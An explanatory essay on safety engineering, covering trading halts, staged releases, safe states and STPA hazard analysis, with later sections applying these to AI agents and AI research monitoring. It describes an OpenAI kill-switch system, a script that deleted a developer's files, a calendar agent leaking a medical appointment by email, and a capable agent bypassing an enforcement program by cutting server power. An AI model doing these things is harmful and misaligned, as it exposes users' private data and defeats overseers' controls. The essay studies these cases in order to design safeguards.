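A five-second pause appears to have halted the fall in the futures market in 2010. US regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares. If a share's price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. A separate rule stops the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day.

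The whole-market pause took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed each time, but on one of those days the index still closed 12% down. A pause gives people time to check prices and find buyers, but it cannot make people want to buy.

Pauses in trading individual shares worked less well on 24 August 2015, when there were nearly 1,300 of them in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, so pausing the shares also disrupted trading in the funds. Without reliable share prices, traders could not judge what the funds were worth, and some funds sold for far less than the value of their holdings.

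China had a worse experience with the rule it introduced in January 2016, which paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both limits took effect on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. The usual explanation is that investors hurried to sell before the second limit stopped trading. American regulators had left a wider gap between limits, with the second pause at 13%. These are single episodes, so nobody can be sure how each market would have behaved without the rule.

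### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company sends new software to a small share of its customers, watches for trouble, and then either sends it to the rest or restores the old version. CrowdStrike adopted the method after its faulty update in 2024. If it had sent that file to 1% of the 8 million affected computers and waited two hours, about 80,000 would have crashed. At 15 minutes each, the repairs would have taken 20,000 hours of work instead of 2 million.

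The other 99% would have waited two hours for protection against a new kind of attack, so how long to wait depends on how fast attackers move. A short trial can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one computer in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it will affect none of the 1,000 computers in a first stage.

Rollback works only on machines that can still receive instructions, which many of CrowdStrike's customers no longer had, and it does not restore deleted data.

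### Limits on what an automated system may do

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a US Navy pilot who aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft in front, as the test plan required, and fired. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software, which could substitute a better-placed missile, fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew about this ability. A rule that software may never replace a dummy with a live missile would have removed the danger.

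AI agents need many such rules because they can combine tools in ways nobody has listed. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent that can read events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but it tells colleagues the reason in an email.

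One proposal is for a program outside the agent to check each tool call before it runs. The program would block some actions, such as sending private details by email, and require others, such as telling everyone invited to an event that its time has changed. It would allow safe actions without asking and refer doubtful ones to the user. *Soteria* (2026) similarly gives each tool a condition that must hold before the agent may call it.

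Doshi and colleagues tested the calendar rules on a mathematical model of the system, using a program that searched every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the agent in the model could still reschedule meetings. This is strong evidence about the model, but it doesn't cover a running agent. The protection also depends on correct labels, since a rule about private details does nothing if a private appointment is mislabeled "public".

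A limit sometimes blocks the right action. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that its switches did not register weight on the wheels, so its thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop faster, but this pushed the aircraft forwards and it ran into a highway embankment. The limit resembled the one at Warsaw in 1993, but here the pilots' response to it made things worse.

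### Withdrawing before conditions worsen

An operator can take a system out of danger while there is still time, as Waymo did when it paused its service before a storm. The decision depends on what a needless withdrawal costs. Suppose a pause costs $200,000 in lost fares and a stranded fleet would cost $5 million. Pausing saves money on average when the chance of stranding exceeds 200,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = 4%. If a company pauses at exactly 4%, an average of 24 out of 25 pauses will turn out to be unnecessary. Managers who judge each pause by its outcome will probably soon stop ordering them.

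Withdrawal also removes a service when other people may need it. Wind turbines traditionally shut down at wind speeds of about 25 metres a second to prevent damage. If a storm exceeds that speed at hundreds of turbines at once, the grid quickly loses their power. Many newer turbines reduce their output gradually instead, which gives other power stations time to respond, but they wear more because they keep turning in the storm.

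### Backups of a different kind, and the Fermi reactor

A backup that works on a different principle is less likely to fail along with the original. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging signals with them directly and tells the pilots to climb or descend. It does not depend on air traffic controllers, so it can catch a controller's mistake.

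TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on board aircraft, can also contradict the air traffic controller. On 1 July 2002 two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller, who did not know this, told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Either TCAS or the controller alone would probably have kept them apart. Pilots now have clear instructions to follow TCAS if the two conflict.

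A safety feature can also cause an accident, as at the Fermi reactor in 1966. Engineers had added zirconium plates to the bottom of the vessel to protect the steel if fuel ever melted and fell. One of the plates broke loose and blocked the liquid sodium coolant. The plates were always in the coolant's path, although they would have been useful only after a meltdown. Engineers repaired the reactor, and it ran again from 1970 to 1972.

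The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Adding two safety devices increases the number of parts by 20% but the number of pairs by 47%, to 66. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, but someone has to check which ones do.

Some backups also have a hidden dependency in common with the system they protect. In 2013 batteries on two Boeing 787s overheated within two weeks. The manufacturer had expected one such event in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. Valves were supposed to direct smoke out of the aircraft, but on one of the 787s the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered them. A designer who asks only whether a backup uses different technology would miss this. The electricity, space, cooling and instructions that the backup relies on matter as much.

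### When is it safe to stop?

A safe state is a condition, such as stopped or switched off, that a system enters when it cannot continue normally. Whether that condition is safe depends on the surroundings. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars near Seattle with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. A disabled car is in a safe state in a car park, but when the cars travelled on a ferry, they moved with their engines off and the device disabled every one. Tow trucks had to drag them off before the ferries could run again.

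Stopping a process is safe if it holds no energy that keeps acting after the stop, nothing else depends on it, and it can stay where it is. A pump often meets all three conditions, a nuclear reactor fails the first, and an aircraft in flight fails the last.

The answer also determines how readily an automatic stop should act. Suppose each of two independent sensors misses one real danger in 100 and gives a false alarm in one check in 100. If either sensor can stop the machine, the system misses only one danger in 10,000, but about one check in 50 causes a false stop. If both must agree, the system misses about one danger in 50, but only one check in 10,000 causes a false stop. Letting either sensor stop the machine suits a pump, while requiring both to agree suits an aircraft engine, where a false stop can itself be the disaster.

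Research on AI models is more like the pump. OpenAI's Control Room system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each research job gets an identity number. Whenever the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still valid. A stop order cancels the number, so stopping the job does not depend on the job's own code. The delay exists because the software stores the results of recent checks for a short time to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request, so one fault can halt all research. That is a sensible safe state for research but would be a poor choice for a model helping to run a hospital.

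The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring program gives the order. In the September case, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run did not stop automatically, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after that. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company on "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". If someone had given the order when the review began, the new system would have ended the run in under 19 minutes, almost all of it spent on detection.

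CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also points out that the job's other programs may continue after the model stops. Control Room would not have stopped the clean-up script that deleted a developer's live files, because the script needed nothing more from the model once it was running. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the system or how many stops were false alarms. The monitoring probably costs more than the switch. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the company's estimate that monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

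### Leveson's hazard analysis

Designers need some way to choose among these methods before an accident. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control to a system that may exist only on paper. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as deaths, damage or lost data, and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that causes a loss in the worst surroundings. A release of radioactive material is a hazard. The direction of the wind is not, because designers cannot control it. Each hazard, turned round, becomes a rule that the system must keep.
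2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process, by which commands, and with what feedback.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each command, analysts go through the four ways on Leveson's list in which an action can be unsafe. Each entry must include the circumstances. Braking is dangerous "during a normal takeoff" and necessary after landing.
4. Find out how each unsafe action could come about, and how a safe command could fail to take effect.

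The method considers the worst case and gives no probabilities. Analysts must include an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might not work.

### An AI agent that restarts servers

Suppose an online shop runs on 20 servers and needs 15 of them at its busiest. An AI agent looks for malfunctioning servers and restarts them. Each restart takes five minutes. An on-call engineer supervises the agent.

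The losses are that customers cannot buy (L1) and that the shop loses orders (L2). The first hazard is that fewer servers are working than the shop needs (H1, leading to L1). The second is that a server stops while it holds the only copy of an order (H2, leading to L2). The control structure looks like this:

```
            ENGINEER ON CALL
  permissions, |        ^  agent's messages,
  pause        v        |  alarms
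                AI AGENT
  restart a    |        ^  health check of each
  server       v        |  server every 10 seconds
               20 SERVERS
                   |
            SHARED DATABASE
```

The agent has one command, so the third step is short.

| Way to go wrong | Unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Command withheld | The agent leaves a frozen server alone when the other servers cannot carry the load | H1 |
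| Command given | The agent restarts a working server when only 15 are working | H1 |
| Command given | The agent restarts a server that holds the only copy of an order | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent restarts another server before earlier ones have returned, when the shop cannot spare it | H1 |
| Too long | The agent keeps working through a planned restart of all the servers as the evening rush begins | H1 |

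The fourth step is to ask why a capable agent would do these things. One cause is the health check, which tests whether a server can get an answer from the database. If the database slows down, all 20 servers fail the check even though none is broken. The agent takes a failed check to mean a faulty server, so it restarts one server every 10 seconds. The sixth restart, after 50 seconds, leaves 14 servers running. After 190 seconds none are running, and the first will not return until five minutes have passed. Each returning server then loads its data from the database, which slows the database further.

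Other causes involve the agent's links to its other copies and to the engineer. Two copies might each count 16 working servers and each restart one. The engineer might press pause, but if the agent reads messages only between tasks, the command has no effect until the restarts are over. The agent might also report "restarted unhealthy servers", which would give the engineer no reason to suspect the database.

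These causes suggest limits, which a separate program should enforce between the agent and the servers:

- It refuses to restart a working server unless 16 others are working, so that one more can fail without a shortage.
- It counts the working servers itself, from the customers they are serving, and handles requests one at a time, so two agents cannot act on the same count.
- If more than three servers fail the check within a minute, it blocks all restarts and calls the engineer, because the cause is probably shared.
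- It confirms that another machine has a copy of every order before it stops a server.
- The engineer's pause goes to this program, so it works whatever the agent is doing.

In the database case, the third rule would stop the agent at once and keep all 20 servers up. But occasionally every server does need a restart, for instance when a fault slowly fills their memory, and then the shop has to wait for a person. The program is also a new part that can break. If it fails, the agent should be unable to restart anything, but engineers should still be able to restart servers by hand. An analyst would then add the program to the diagram and repeat the steps.

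### How STPA compares with older methods

Two older methods are common. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each part could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Neither method is designed primarily to find harm caused by parts that work.

Leveson and Thomas write that, in every comparison, STPA has found everything the older methods found and much more, at lower cost. They developed or teach the method, and other researchers report more mixed results. For *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner trained 21 students in all three methods. Three groups of seven applied each method to one of three systems (a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or TCAS) and listed the safety requirements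 for the software.

| Method | Share of all the requirements found by any method | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA found about 36% more than FMEA but took 23% more time, so its advantage per hour was only about 10%. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two-hour sessions, so they might have found more with more time. The results come from three lists per method, written by people with little experience, and even the best method missed more than half of what all the methods found together.

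Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* preferred STPA to functional hazard analysis, another established method. An industry comparison of six approaches to digital controls in nuclear plants, recorded in NRC notes, concluded that no single one was enough. A separate study for NRC judged that STPA could simplify the regulator's guidance on such controls. Together, these findings support using STPA alongside the older methods more than replacing them, particularly where broken parts are still the main danger.

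### STPA applied to AI

Doshi and colleagues started with STPA when developing their calendar rules. They listed what each affected person would value, turned each value into a possible loss, and worked back to the agent's behaviour. This helped them identify the risk of an agent leaking private details in an email before any real agent had done so.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help with safety analysis. It treats the language model, the program that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards it identifies include a report being emailed with unresolved errors and a misleading system description steering the analysis. These hazards arise in the software around the model, so a better model would not remove them. The paper also regards the effort STPA requires as the main obstacle to its wider use, which agrees better with the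 students' times than with the handbook.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. One resulting rule is that safeguards must match what the model can do. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. In the server example, a more capable agent might bypass the program that enforces the limits by restarting a machine another way, such as cutting its power through a management tool. A company can apply the rule only if it tests for such abilities before it installs each new model, and a test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for.
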